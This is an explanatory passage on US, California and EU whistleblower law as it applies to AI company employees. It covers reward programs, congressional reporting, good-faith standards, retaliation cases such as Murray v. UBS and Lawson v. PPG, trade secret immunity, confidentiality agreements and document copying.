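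Since October 2026 the Justice Department has also offered $10,000 to $30,000 for tips that lead to criminal charges for certain kinds of fraud. The Justice Department (2026) says the early payment is meant to encourage prompt reports. The program covers fraud on programs run by the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), so it might reward an employee whose company cheated on a military AI contract. It doesn't cover theft of a private company's model weights. The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) requires tips to be truthful, complete and in writing, and it excludes people who actively took part in the fraud.

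### What a committee looks for

Congressional committees choose which reports to take up, and no statute governs that choice. Staff usually read the reports first and look for documents, a second person who can confirm the story, and a problem that affects many people. They also consider whether the subject falls within the committee's work and interests its chair, who normally controls hearings and subpoenas. A committee can pass over a report because it is busy with something else.

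Legislators, unlike prosecutors, can act on a danger that breaks no law. In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He could raise this without identifying a broken promise or a theft. His testimony described almost exactly what S.1792, introduced eight months later, calls an AI security vulnerability.

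A congressional committee can write to a company, refer the matter to an agency, question witnesses in public or propose a law, but it can't fine the company or order it to change a password or rehire a fired engineer. Members can also press prosecutors, as Grassley (2026) did in an April letter to the Justice Department about its dismissals of whistleblowers' lawsuits. Such a letter may make officials more careful, but it can't revive a dismissed lawsuit.

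State legislatures handle reports in much the same way. In August 2024, Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo publicly urged California to adopt SB 1047, an AI safety bill with whistleblower protections. The Legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Some of its ideas became law the next year in SB 53.

Confidentiality is weaker in Congress than at an agency. Committees often agree to protect a source, but the Constitution shields members from lawsuits over what they say in a hearing, so a company could do little if a senator read its secrets aloud at one. An engineer should therefore give a committee even fewer technical details than she would give the FBI.

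She should also check that the law protects her for going there, since section 1102.5 and SB 53 may not.

### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker also called Mudge, became Twitter's head of security in 2020, after intruders took over the accounts of several famous people. Twitter fired him in January 2022. That July, with help from the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid, he sent disclosures to the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. Congressional committees received a redacted version.

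Zatko alleged that about half of Twitter's employees had access to sensitive systems or data, and that the company kept too few records to know what they did with it. He said about half of its servers ran outdated software. He also alleged that Twitter had misled its board and the FTC about its security, and that the Indian government had forced it to hire a government agent. The access problem he described resembles the shared password, though Twitter could lose users' private data, while an AI developer may have only its weights to lose.

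The Washington Post and CNN made the story public on August 23, 2022. The Post said it got its copy from a senior Democratic congressional aide. The agencies had held the same material for weeks without it appearing in the press.

Twitter replied that it had fired Zatko for "ineffective leadership and poor performance" and that his account was full of inaccuracies and lacked important context. Zatko said he had lost his job after objecting to misleading information given to the board. Both claims could be partly true, since he could have managed poorly and still been right about security.

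The Senate Judiciary Committee acted fastest, questioning Zatko on September 13, three weeks after the story broke. At the hearing, he added that the FBI had warned Twitter about a suspected Chinese agent on its payroll. Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, declined to appear, citing the company's lawsuit against Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying Twitter. The senators therefore heard only Zatko's side, and a court would not have accepted that as a test of his allegations.

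At the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham said he was working with Senator Elizabeth Warren on a new agency to regulate technology companies. They introduced a bill in July 2023, but Congress didn't pass it.

The FTC had the clearest power over Twitter, because a 2011 settlement required the company to maintain a security program. Twitter had already paid $150 million in May 2022 for a separate violation of that settlement, using phone numbers collected for security to target advertising. The FTC continued to investigate Twitter's compliance after Zatko's report. After Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed much of its staff, the FTC shifted its investigation to what was happening under him. The FTC isn't known to have penalized Twitter over Zatko's allegations.

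Neither the SEC nor the Justice Department is known to have brought a case based on Zatko's disclosures. That is weak evidence against him, because agencies drop investigations for many reasons and rarely explain why. A Delaware judge allowed Musk to add the disclosures to his case for abandoning the Twitter purchase, but he completed the deal before they could be tested at trial.

The only money Zatko is known to have received came from Twitter. The Wall Street Journal reported that in June 2022, shortly before he went to the agencies, the company agreed to pay him about $7 million over lost compensation. The agreement restricted what he could say in public but made exceptions for government whistleblower complaints and testimony to Congress.

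## How do courts decide whether a reporter acted in good faith?

In a retaliation case, a judge or jury decides whether the employer punished someone for making a protected report. Courts spend little time on the whistleblower's character, and a report can be protected even if it was wrong or the person who made it hated her boss.

Most American whistleblower laws require a reporter's belief to be honest and reasonable. The reporter's motives are largely irrelevant, although in everyday speech "good faith" means both an honest belief and decent motives.

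### Honest and reasonable

Suppose an engineer sees in a log that a very large file went from her company's weights storage to an unfamiliar server at 3 a.m. She tells the FBI that someone has stolen the model. The server turns out to be a new backup system, and the company fires her for the false alarm.

An employee who reports a theft to the FBI that turns out to be a backup can still have a claim under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code if she actually believed there was a theft and a reasonable person in her position could have believed it too. Her claim fails if she knew about the backup and called the FBI to embarrass her manager, even if the log would have alarmed a stranger, because she didn't believe what she reported. If she was sincerely frightened but the log entry was labeled "nightly backup", her claim probably fails because her belief wasn't reasonable.

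The usual test of reasonableness for federal employees comes from *Lachance v. White*, a 1999 decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. John White, a civilian education official at an Air Force base, had criticized new quality standards for the colleges that taught there. The board that hears federal employment disputes found his view reasonable, partly because other people shared it. The appeals court said this wasn't enough, and that the test is what a disinterested observer would conclude from the facts the employee knew or could easily have found out. Congress wrote this test into the Whistleblower Protection Act in 2012.

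By that standard, ten worried colleagues in a group chat would help the engineer less than one look at the backup schedule.

The leading decision under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report suspected fraud at listed companies, is *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011). The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in these cases, issued it after two employees of Parexel, which runs drug trials, reported that colleagues were falsifying trial data. To judge whether an employee's belief was reasonable, the board compared the employee with someone who had the same training and experience and knew the same facts. Under that test, for example, a new member of a safety team might reasonably fail to recognize a backup server, but the engineer who maintains the backups could not.

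In *Sylvester*, the board also dropped an older rule that a complaint must "definitively and specifically" concern one of the kinds of fraud or violation listed in the act. It held that an employee needn't establish every element of a fraud, and that she may report a violation she reasonably thinks is about to happen. An engineer could therefore object to a false statement about access controls in a draft annual report.

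Several federal appeals courts have adopted the board's approach. But since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so *Sylvester* now carries weight only as far as they find it persuasive.

### Why SB 53 has two tests

Under SB 53, a covered employee needs only "good faith" to use the company's anonymous reporting channel, but she must meet a "reasonable cause to believe" standard to be protected from retaliation. LawAI criticizes the two standards as inconsistent.

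A company should want to hear even a badly supported hunch about a dangerous model, and looking into it takes little effort. But legislators had some reason to require more than sincerity for legal protection, because protection restricts whom the company may dismiss. An employee who uses the reporting channel can reduce her risk by writing down what she saw and why it worries her, because a court will judge her belief by what she knew at the time.

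### Grudges and rewards

A bad motive rarely defeats protection. Since 2012, the Whistleblower Protection Act has not excluded disclosures because of the employee's motive. That year, a California appeals court held in *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* that protection under section 1102.5 depends on the nature of the communication, not on why the employee made it. Motives are also irrelevant under the EU Whistleblower Directive, according to its preamble.

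The practical reason for not treating a grudge as bad faith is that people with grudges often know a great deal. An engineer whose manager has ignored her for a year has more reason to resent him than a contented colleague does, and she probably has more to report. It would also be odd to count her hope of a reward against her, since Congress created rewards to encourage reports.

Courts can still consider a reporter's motive as evidence of what she believed. If she lost a promotion and the company finds a message in which she told a friend, "They'll regret passing me over," its lawyers will suggest that she invented the danger. She can rebut most of that argument with a log that shows the danger, especially if she raised the problem before she lost the promotion.

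A reporter would be in much more trouble if she told her manager, "Promote me or I go to the Attorney General." That threat suggests that she wanted something other than to get the vulnerability fixed, and it may be extortion. The company could also say that it fired her for the threat, not the report.

### Who has to prove what

Under section 1102.5, SB 53 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the employee must show that her report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the punishment. If she does, the employer must show by "clear and convincing" evidence, meaning that it is highly probable, that it would have done the same without the report. S.1792, the federal AI whistleblower bill, would adopt the same burdens of proof.

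California employees had trouble benefiting from this rule for almost twenty years. Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG through Lowe's stores. He said his supervisor told him to mix unpopular paints into shades no customer had ordered, so that PPG wouldn't have to buy back unsold stock. He reported this, and PPG later fired him for poor performance.

A federal judge ruled against Lawson under an older three-step test for discrimination cases. That test requires the employer only to state a legitimate reason for its action, and the employee must then show that the reason is a pretext, which Lawson couldn't do (Arent Fox, *California Supreme Court Adopts Employee-Friendly Test for Whistleblower Retaliation Claims*). In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* (2022), Kruger wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that the judge had used the wrong test, because the Labor Code had contained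 its own since 2003. Under the Labor Code's test, the employee must prove that whistleblowing was a contributing factor in the employer's action, and the employer then carries the heavier burden (Sternberg, *California Supreme Court Holds That McDonnell Douglas Standard Should Not Be Used*).

The change matters most when an employer has more than one reason for firing someone. Even if PPG was concerned about Lawson's poor sales, he could still win under the Labor Code if his report also contributed to his firing, unless PPG proved that it would have fired him for the sales figures alone.

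### *Murray v. UBS*

In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a whistleblower suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. Trevor Murray researched commercial mortgage bonds at the bank UBS, and federal rules required him to certify that his reports were independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant them. The supervisor, who had recently given Murray a very strong review, told him to "write what the business line wanted" and then recommended removing him. UBS fired Murray in February 2012, about a month after his second complaint.

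UBS said it was cutting jobs because of a weak market and a $2 billion trading loss in London. A jury didn't find that convincing enough and recommended nearly $1 million in damages. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge hadn't told jurors they had to find that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent", which the Supreme Court took to mean something like animus.

All nine justices disagreed with the appeals court. An employer that fires a whistleblower because of her report breaks the law even if it has no malice toward her, for example if it sincerely thinks she would be happier elsewhere. Justice Samuel Alito added that the employee must still show that the report was one of the employer's reasons.

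UBS and business groups warned that innocent employers would suffer. UBS gave the example of an employee whose whistleblowing drives away a client, leaving her with no work. The Court answered that the employer could defend itself by showing it would have cut her job if the client had left for another reason. The method is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes."

When the case returned to the Second Circuit, the court threw out Murray's verdict again, with one judge dissenting (*Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The majority held that the report must actually have helped cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before it fires a whistleblower. The report affected how the company carried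 out the dismissal, but it may not have been part of the reason for it.

Murray's petition to the Supreme Court, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), says that eight other federal appeals courts accept the looser wording. The justices declined to take the case in November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), so the rule still depends on where an employee sues. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, rejected the looser wording, while the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has used it.

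The difference in wording should change the outcome of few cases. For example, if a manager wrote "she's become a problem since that complaint", the report helped cause the dismissal under either wording.

### A dismissal three weeks later

An engineer at a large frontier developer in San Francisco writes to the head of compliance on March 2. She says that the company's published safety framework promises an individual account to everyone who can access the unreleased weights, but that twelve engineers share a single account. On March 23 the company fires her for reading work email on her personal laptop, which its policy forbids.

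She did break the policy. So do most people on her team, and when the company caught two of them last year it sent each a reminder.

Her report concerns a violation of SB 53, so section 1102.5 covers it. To show that it contributed to the dismissal, she can point to the three weeks, the colleagues who kept their jobs, and the fact that the manager who signed the dismissal had read her message. Gitau and colleagues note that California's SB 497 presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of protected activity, unless the employer rebuts the presumption.

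The company then has to explain why it would have fired an engineer whose laptop held the same material but who had never complained. It caught two such engineers, and both still work there. To win, it needs a real difference between her case and theirs, such as earlier warnings she ignored or a login to the weights that was also on her laptop. Its case would be stronger still if it had an email from February in which her manager had already recommended dismissing her over the laptop.

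Suppose the company found out about the laptop only because it began monitoring her after the report. It might argue that the breach was real regardless of how it was discovered. In *Murray*, the Supreme Court cited a federal employee's case in which the question was what the employer would have done if it had learned the same facts another way. The company had learned the same thing about her two colleagues another way and had sent them reminders, which suggests it would have sent her one too.

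Many such cases are weakest on whether the decision-maker knew who made the report. If the engineer had used an anonymous channel and her manager did not know she wrote the report, it could hardly have been his reason for acting against her. Anonymity therefore makes retaliation harder to prove, though it also makes it less likely. The jurors in *Murray* asked whether "UBS" meant the person who made the final decision or anyone who had contributed to it. The judge told them to consider anyone who knew of Murray's report and, because of it, affected the decision. Under that approach, the company could be liable if an executive who knew about the engineer's report urged her unsuspecting manager to check laptops.

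### Complaining to the Labor Department

An employee who relies on section 1102.5 can go straight to court, or complain to California's Labor Commissioner within a year. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she must first complain to the federal Labor Department, normally within 180 days of the retaliation. OSHA, the branch that handles these complaints, investigates and issues findings. Either side can object within 30 days and get a hearing before an administrative law judge, then appeal to the Administrative Review Board.

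If the Department of Labor hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days, a reporter can move her case to federal court, as Murray did, and the court will consider it afresh. So an OSHA finding against her doesn't have to end her case if she objects in time.

S.1792, a U.S. Senate bill, would also require an employee to complain to the Labor Department before suing. The bill generally gives her six years to sue, or three from the time she learns the important facts, but it borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation law with a 90-day deadline. An engineer who read only the part about lawsuits could miss that deadline and lose her claim. Congress could fix this by writing a longer deadline for complaints into the bill.

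The aviation law also lets the department charge up to $1,000 in legal fees to someone who files a retaliation complaint frivolously or in bad faith. This is small compared with an AI engineer's salary, and it doesn't apply to mistaken security reports.

### Attaullah Baig's lawsuit against Meta

Attaullah Baig, who says he was WhatsApp's head of security, had timing that usually helps an employee. According to his lawsuit, he complained to the SEC in November 2024 about Meta's cybersecurity. He also wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and to its general counsel. In the letter, which Hendrix quotes from the lawsuit, Baig alleged that Meta had violated SEC rules and a 2020 privacy order, and that its central security team had falsified reports to hide decisions not to fix the risk of data theft. He believed that hackers could be taking over as many as 500,000 WhatsApp accounts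 a day.

Meta fired him in February 2025, citing poor performance. Bloomberg Government reports that this was less than two months after he told Zuckerberg about the SEC complaint, and a month after he told Meta about his retaliation complaint to OSHA. He sued that September, seeking reinstatement, back pay and damages.

Meta replied that Baig had exaggerated his role and was a lower-level engineer, according to SpaceDaily. Meta also said that OSHA had dismissed his complaint after finding no retaliation. That is Meta's account, and OSHA's reasons are not public. The dismissal is evidence in Meta's favor, but it didn't bind the court.

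The court has not weighed the timing. Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the case in March because Baig hadn't plausibly alleged activity that Sarbanes-Oxley protects. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling didn't decide whether WhatsApp was secure or whether Meta fired Baig fairly.

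Meta has asked Beeler to reject the fourth version of Baig's complaint permanently, partly because, according to Law360, it still doesn't show that the managers responsible knew about his reports. The request appears to be pending. A letter to the chief executive proves that someone important knew, but Baig also has to connect that knowledge to the people who judged his work or pushed to fire him.

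His reports might have fitted another law better than Sarbanes-Oxley, which requires a link to fraud or to SEC rules. For employees who work in California, section 1102.5 requires only a violation of federal law, such as breaching an FTC privacy order.

### What a successful employee gets

| | S.1792 (not enacted) | Sarbanes-Oxley | Section 1102.5 and SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Reinstatement with seniority | Reinstatement with seniority | A court can order reinstatement, even while the case is pending |
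| Lost pay | Double, with interest | Single, with interest | Single, as damages |
| Other money | Compensatory damages and legal costs | Special damages and legal costs | Damages and legal fees |
| Penalty for retaliation | None | Up to 10 years in prison, but only for retaliating over truthful information given to law enforcement about a federal offense | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Forced arbitration | Banned | Banned | Often allowed |

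LawAI calls California's $10,000 penalty "meagre", and it is only 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for large frontier developers. But the penalty, which has gone to the employee since 2024, is added to damages that LawAI acknowledges can be far larger. Comparing it with S.1792's double back pay would therefore be misleading, since S.1792 has no penalty.

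The bill's clearest advantage for AI workers may be its ban on forced arbitration, in which a private arbitrator hears the case, usually without publicity. A company that fears embarrassment more than paying damages would rather avoid a public jury trial.

Double back pay would do little to deter an AI company if a court counted only cash, because much of an engineer's pay can be equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Doubling a year's cash pay would give an engineer roughly $480,000 to $620,000, which is about what she would have earned anyway in cash and equity.

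Courts haven't settled whether shares she hadn't yet earned would count. Gitau and colleagues point to *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a court held that stock options are not wages. They want S.1792 to expressly include equity.

The proposal would also protect employees on work visas, whose right to stay in the country may depend on their employer. An employee who could show that she was about to lose that right because of retaliation could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her case continued.

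Another proposal would let officials seek a court order keeping a whistleblower in her job during the case. The bill may already partly provide for this, because the aviation law it borrows from allows the Labor Department to order reinstatement before a final decision. But courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such early orders under Sarbanes-Oxley, so an explicit provision in the bill would still help.

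The most ambitious proposal is a fine of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, that could reach $50 million. Another proposal would make it a crime for an individual to retaliate deliberately over any report that the bill protects, punishable by up to a year in prison, or five years in the most serious cases.

A fine of that size could discourage companies from removing careless employees when the rules make retaliation fairly easy to prove. Under *Murray*, a company can break the law without malice, and it loses if it can't show to a high standard that it would have taken the same action without the report. Gitau and colleagues would add a 90-day presumption in the employee's favor. Suppose a manager has good reason to think that an engineer is careless with the model weights but has kept poor records. If she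 has just filed a report, and removing her could lead to a $50 million fine, the company's lawyers may advise leaving her where she is, even though the law is meant to improve security.

The company could reduce the problem by suspending her access on full pay while it gathers evidence, though she might call the suspension retaliation too. The proposed fine is also a maximum, so officials could ask for much less after an honest mistake.

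It would be better to reserve the revenue-based fine for deliberate retaliation, as Gitau and colleagues already do with the criminal penalty. An employee whose company made an honest mistake would still get back her job, pay and shares.

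## How is a good-faith report told apart from a dispute over confidential information?

Courts look mainly at what the employee disclosed, how much of it, how she got it and who received it. An engineer has a strong claim to protection if she tells the Attorney General in confidence about one broken security promise, but not if she copies thousands of design files before joining a competitor, even if one of the files happens to show a violation. Many disputes are harder to classify because a single message can be both a warning and a breach of confidence.

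### Why evidence of a flaw is often secret

Suppose an engineer wants to show that two former employees can still copy her company's model weights. Her best evidence is a diagram of the storage system, the list of accounts that can open it and the log of recent copies, all of which would also be useful to a thief. The problem is worse for a tester who finds that a model gives help with nerve agents, because the transcript that proves it also contains that help.

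The company can protect such information through trade secret law and through a confidentiality agreement. Trade secret law covers information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, provided the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A confidentiality agreement is a contract and usually covers far more. The fact that twelve people share a password is of little use to a competitor, so it is probably not a trade secret, but a typical agreement would still forbid the engineer from telling an outsider.

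LawAI warns that unlimited protection would let a company get a rival's weights by hiring someone with access to them, which it says would harm research in the long run. A developer has less reason to pay for a discovery if its competitors will soon have it too.

If a law protected every disclosure, a worker could give a new employer a rival's plans and claim protection as a whistleblower. Technology companies already sue each other over confidential information that departing employees allegedly take with them. Apple has sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, accusing them of using its trade secrets to help OpenAI enter consumer hardware. OpenAI countersued on November 27, 2026, and says that 400 people have left Apple to join it, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). OpenAI also alleges that one of its former employees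 viewed plans for an unreleased product before going to Apple, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Accuses Apple of Using Former OpenAI Employee* (2026) reports. Apple denies the counterclaims.

But confidentiality rules can also silence people with something important to say. LawAI points out that an agreement can deter an employee even when a court might refuse to enforce it, and that very few people turn down a job over the hiring paperwork. A company with nothing to hide may still choose the broadest wording to be safe.

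In June 2024, current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that they called the company reckless without offering many details. If the signatories were right about the agreements, those agreements probably kept them from giving details that would have made their warning harder to ignore.

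LawAI's concern about poaching is a good reason not to protect disclosures to competitors, and some reason not to protect disclosures to the public. It is a poor reason to restrict confidential reports made to a government agency, because rivals learn nothing from them.

### The trade secret immunity, condition by condition

Congress drew roughly that line in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The act gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret "in confidence" to a government official or an attorney, and do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

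An engineer discloses a secret in confidence if she emails it to the Attorney General's office and asks the staff to keep it private. If she copies a journalist, the immunity doesn't cover what she sent the journalist.

The official can be federal, state or local, and the disclosure can reach the official "directly or indirectly", for example through the engineer's lawyer. Supervisors aren't on the list, but they seldom need to be, because a supervisor is often already entitled to know the secret. The omission of outside evaluators matters a great deal, because they may not be entitled to know it.

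An employee's grudge probably doesn't affect the immunity, because "solely" refers to the purpose of the disclosure, not how she feels about her boss. Whistleblower law also mostly disregards grudges. But if an engineer gives a design document to an official and also shows it to a rival company at a job interview, the immunity would not cover what she disclosed at the interview. Her employer would also use the interview to argue that she had taken the document for her career all along.

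The person reporting only has to suspect a violation, so she can be wrong. The act doesn't say how strong her grounds must be. It does require her to suspect that a law was broken, which leaves out a large category of AI dangers.

The act also lets people include trade secrets in court filings made under seal. An employee who sues for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation may give the secrets to her lawyer and use them in the case, again under seal. Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. A company that leaves it out can still sue the employee, but it can't recover its legal fees or the extra damages that courts award for deliberate misappropriation.

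The immunity applies to trade secret law, so it doesn't expressly bar a lawsuit for breach of contract. It also doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the information. Protection from dismissal has to come from a separate whistleblower law.

This last limit causes a problem in California, where section 1102.5 doesn't apply to an employer's action against someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. Suppose the engineer reports to the Attorney General that the company has broken its published safety framework, and she attaches the storage diagram. The company probably can't win trade secret damages from her, but it could still claim that it fired her for sending the diagram, not for making the report. She could reply that a disclosure isn't a breach if federal law permits it, which seems the better reading. She could avoid the argument by telling the investigators that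 the diagram exists and letting them demand it.

### Secrets about dangers that break no law

Suppose a tester in San Francisco finds that a new model can correct a novice's mistakes in making a nerve agent. Her company plans to release the model anyway, and no law forbids that. If her job is to assess such risks, SB 53 protects her from retaliation when she warns the Attorney General, and the company can't use a contract to stop her.

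If her warning contains a trade secret, though, the federal immunity doesn't clearly cover it, because she doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. SB 53 has no trade secret immunity either. The company may therefore be able to sue her over what the report contains, even though SB 53 protects her job for making it. She might argue that the lawsuit is itself retaliation, but she would have to pay a lawyer to do so.

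Few companies would want to be seen suing someone for a confidential warning about nerve agents, and they would struggle to show that the warning had cost them anything. But the threat of a lawsuit may still deter an employee who can't afford one.

Asking a lawyer whether the test results reveal a violation arguably counts as "investigating" one. The immunity would then cover what she shows the lawyer. If the lawyer finds no violation, she should still leave the secrets out of her warning. She could tell the Attorney General, without including the chemistry, that the model helped in three of five attempts and that the company's own testers recorded this on a certain date.

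Congress could close the gap by extending the immunity to disclosures about substantial and specific dangers. These disclosures would still have to be made in confidence to an official or a lawyer, so the change would not help competitors.

### *Unum v. Loftus*

Even an employee who meets every condition may have to prove it in a lawsuit. Timothy Loftus was a director in the disability benefits department of Unum, an insurance company. In September 2016 one of Unum's lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation into how the company handled claims. Within days, security cameras recorded him carrying documents out of the office. Unum demanded them back and he refused, so it sued him for taking its property and misappropriating trade secrets.

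Loftus asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the trade secret claims, saying he had given the documents to his lawyer to report and investigate violations of the law, which the immunity allows. The judge refused in December 2016 because he treated the immunity as a defense that Loftus had to support with evidence, and there was almost no evidence at that stage. The court didn't know which documents Loftus had taken, whether he had given all of them to his lawyer, or whether he was using them for anything else. It also ordered him to give up the documents while the case continued.

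Critics of the ruling rightly say that it deprives the immunity of much of its value, because someone who fears a lawsuit wants to avoid it altogether rather than win it two years later. But the judge couldn't accept Loftus's account of his own purposes just because Loftus had asserted it. If he had, any employee caught with confidential documents could end the case by hiring a lawyer and handing over the documents to that lawyer.

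Courts can decide the question early when the facts are clear enough. In 2018 a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed a trade secret claim by the drug company Lannett against a former employee who was suing it for discrimination. She had given the disputed documents to her lawyer in that case.

If an employee gives her lawyer everything she took, keeps no copy, and lists what each document shows, the court will be able to answer most of the questions it couldn't answer about Loftus.

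### Agreements that get in the way

The SEC has gone further than most agencies in stopping companies from using contracts to keep people quiet. Its Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, prohibits "any action to impede" a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

The SEC first enforced the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. Witnesses in KBR's internal investigations had to sign a statement saying the company could discipline them for discussing the interview without its legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no one the statement had silenced, but KBR agreed to pay $130,000 because the wording could have that effect. Penalties have since grown, and in 2023 the hedge fund D. E. Shaw agreed to pay $10 million, partly over employment agreements that forbade staff to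 share confidential information with outsiders and made no exception for the SEC.

The rule also applies to private companies, so OpenAI's whistleblowers could rely on it. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reports that they asked the commissioners to immediately approve an investigation into the company's earlier agreements. The SEC isn't known to have penalized OpenAI over those agreements. Senators also asked the company for answers, but the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, thought the senators' requests were "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

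Rule 21F-17 covers only reports to the SEC about securities violations, but California law covers some other reports. Section 1102.5 bars employers from adopting policies that prevent staff from reporting violations to the government, and SB 53 bars frontier developers from using a policy or contract to stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic dangers.

S.1792 would prevent a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who has made a protected disclosure. Gitau and colleagues want the bill also to forbid companies from impeding or discouraging reports, as the SEC's rule does. This change is sensible because, under the bill as written, an employee could defeat an overly broad agreement only after she had spoken. That would not help an employee who believes the agreement and stays silent.

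### European exceptions

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 gives an engineer in Paris more room to disclose secrets. It makes an exception for someone who reveals "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. Misconduct needn't be illegal, so the exception may cover disclosing a reckless decision to release a model, which the American immunity would not. It also doesn't limit her to telling officials and lawyers, though a court would probably find it harder to believe that publishing a weapon recipe served the public.

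Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a person may also lawfully report a trade secret if the report concerns a breach of EU law and she reasonably believes she needs to include the secret to reveal the breach. No employment contract can remove this right. But if there is no breach, she has only the exception in trade secret law, which may protect her from damages without protecting her job.

Under the whistleblower directive, a person who meets its conditions isn't liable for obtaining information unless the way she obtained it was itself a crime. According to its preamble, this applies even if she copies documents or takes them from the building in breach of her contract, or opens files she doesn't normally use at work. But hacking into a system remains a crime under national law.

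### When an employee copies documents

American courts have no such rule and decide case by case whether copying was reasonable. A federal appeals court set out an influential list of factors in 2008, in the case of Kathy Niswander, who handled claims for the Cincinnati Insurance Company. She had joined a lawsuit accusing the company of paying women less than men. When her lawyers asked for relevant documents, she sent them files on customers' insurance claims. The files had nothing to do with pay, but she said they would remind her of times her managers had retaliated against her. The company fired her for breaching customers' privacy.

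The court asked how she had obtained the papers, who received them, what they contained, why she had handed them over, what the company's privacy policy said, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking the policy. It helped her that she had the papers because of her work and gave them only to her lawyers. But she lost because the papers were confidential and didn't show any discrimination, and she could have written down what she remembered instead of handing them over.

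The outcome of Mary Cafasso's case depended mostly on how much company data she copied. She was a senior scientist at a General Dynamics subsidiary and suspected it of defrauding the government. After learning that she would lose her job, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of data, or tens of thousands of pages. They included messages with the company's lawyers, other firms' trade secrets and a patent application that the government had ordered kept secret. She sued under the False Claims Act, and the company countersued for breach of her confidentiality agreement.

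In 2011 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for the company. The court saw some merit in letting whistleblowers breach such agreements on public policy grounds, but didn't decide whether the law allows it. It said anyone seeking that exception would have to show why taking the documents was reasonably necessary to pursue the claim. Cafasso couldn't show this for what the judges called a "vast and indiscriminate appropriation" of files. She said she had been in a hurry, but that only partly explained why she copied eleven gigabytes.

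Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the San Diego bank BofI, copied documents about suspected wrongdoing and went to federal regulators. The bank sued him for keeping confidential information on his own devices. Erhart said he had copied only documents related to his allegations, had come across most of them in his work, and feared the bank would destroy them. In 2017 a federal judge let his defense proceed toward trial because public policy could excuse copying that was reasonable given what he was reporting. A jury awarded him $1.5 million in his own lawsuit in 2022.

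Based on these cases, if one page of the access log shows the broken promise, an engineer should take only that page, not the whole year's log, or just describe it to an investigator. Copying is easier to justify if she has a specific reason to think the evidence will soon disappear.

An employee who reports a vulnerability should use only files she is allowed to open for her job. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that an employee doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by misusing information she is entitled to access. The decision doesn't protect someone who borrows a colleague's login, and a company can still fire or sue an employee whose access was legal.

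Copying for a competitor usually looks different on all of these points. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. It alleged that he had copied confidential files to a personal device after accepting a job at OpenAI, and had renamed files and deleted records to hide it. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Even if some of those files had shown a security violation at xAI, the copying xAI describes would not have been a report, because he hadn't selected the files for that reason or given them to anyone who could act on the violation.

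Concealment doesn't reliably indicate bad faith, because a whistleblower who expects to be fired hides what she is doing, just as a thief does. An engineer who secretly photographs one log page and sends it to the FBI has a much better case than someone who openly copies the whole archive.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

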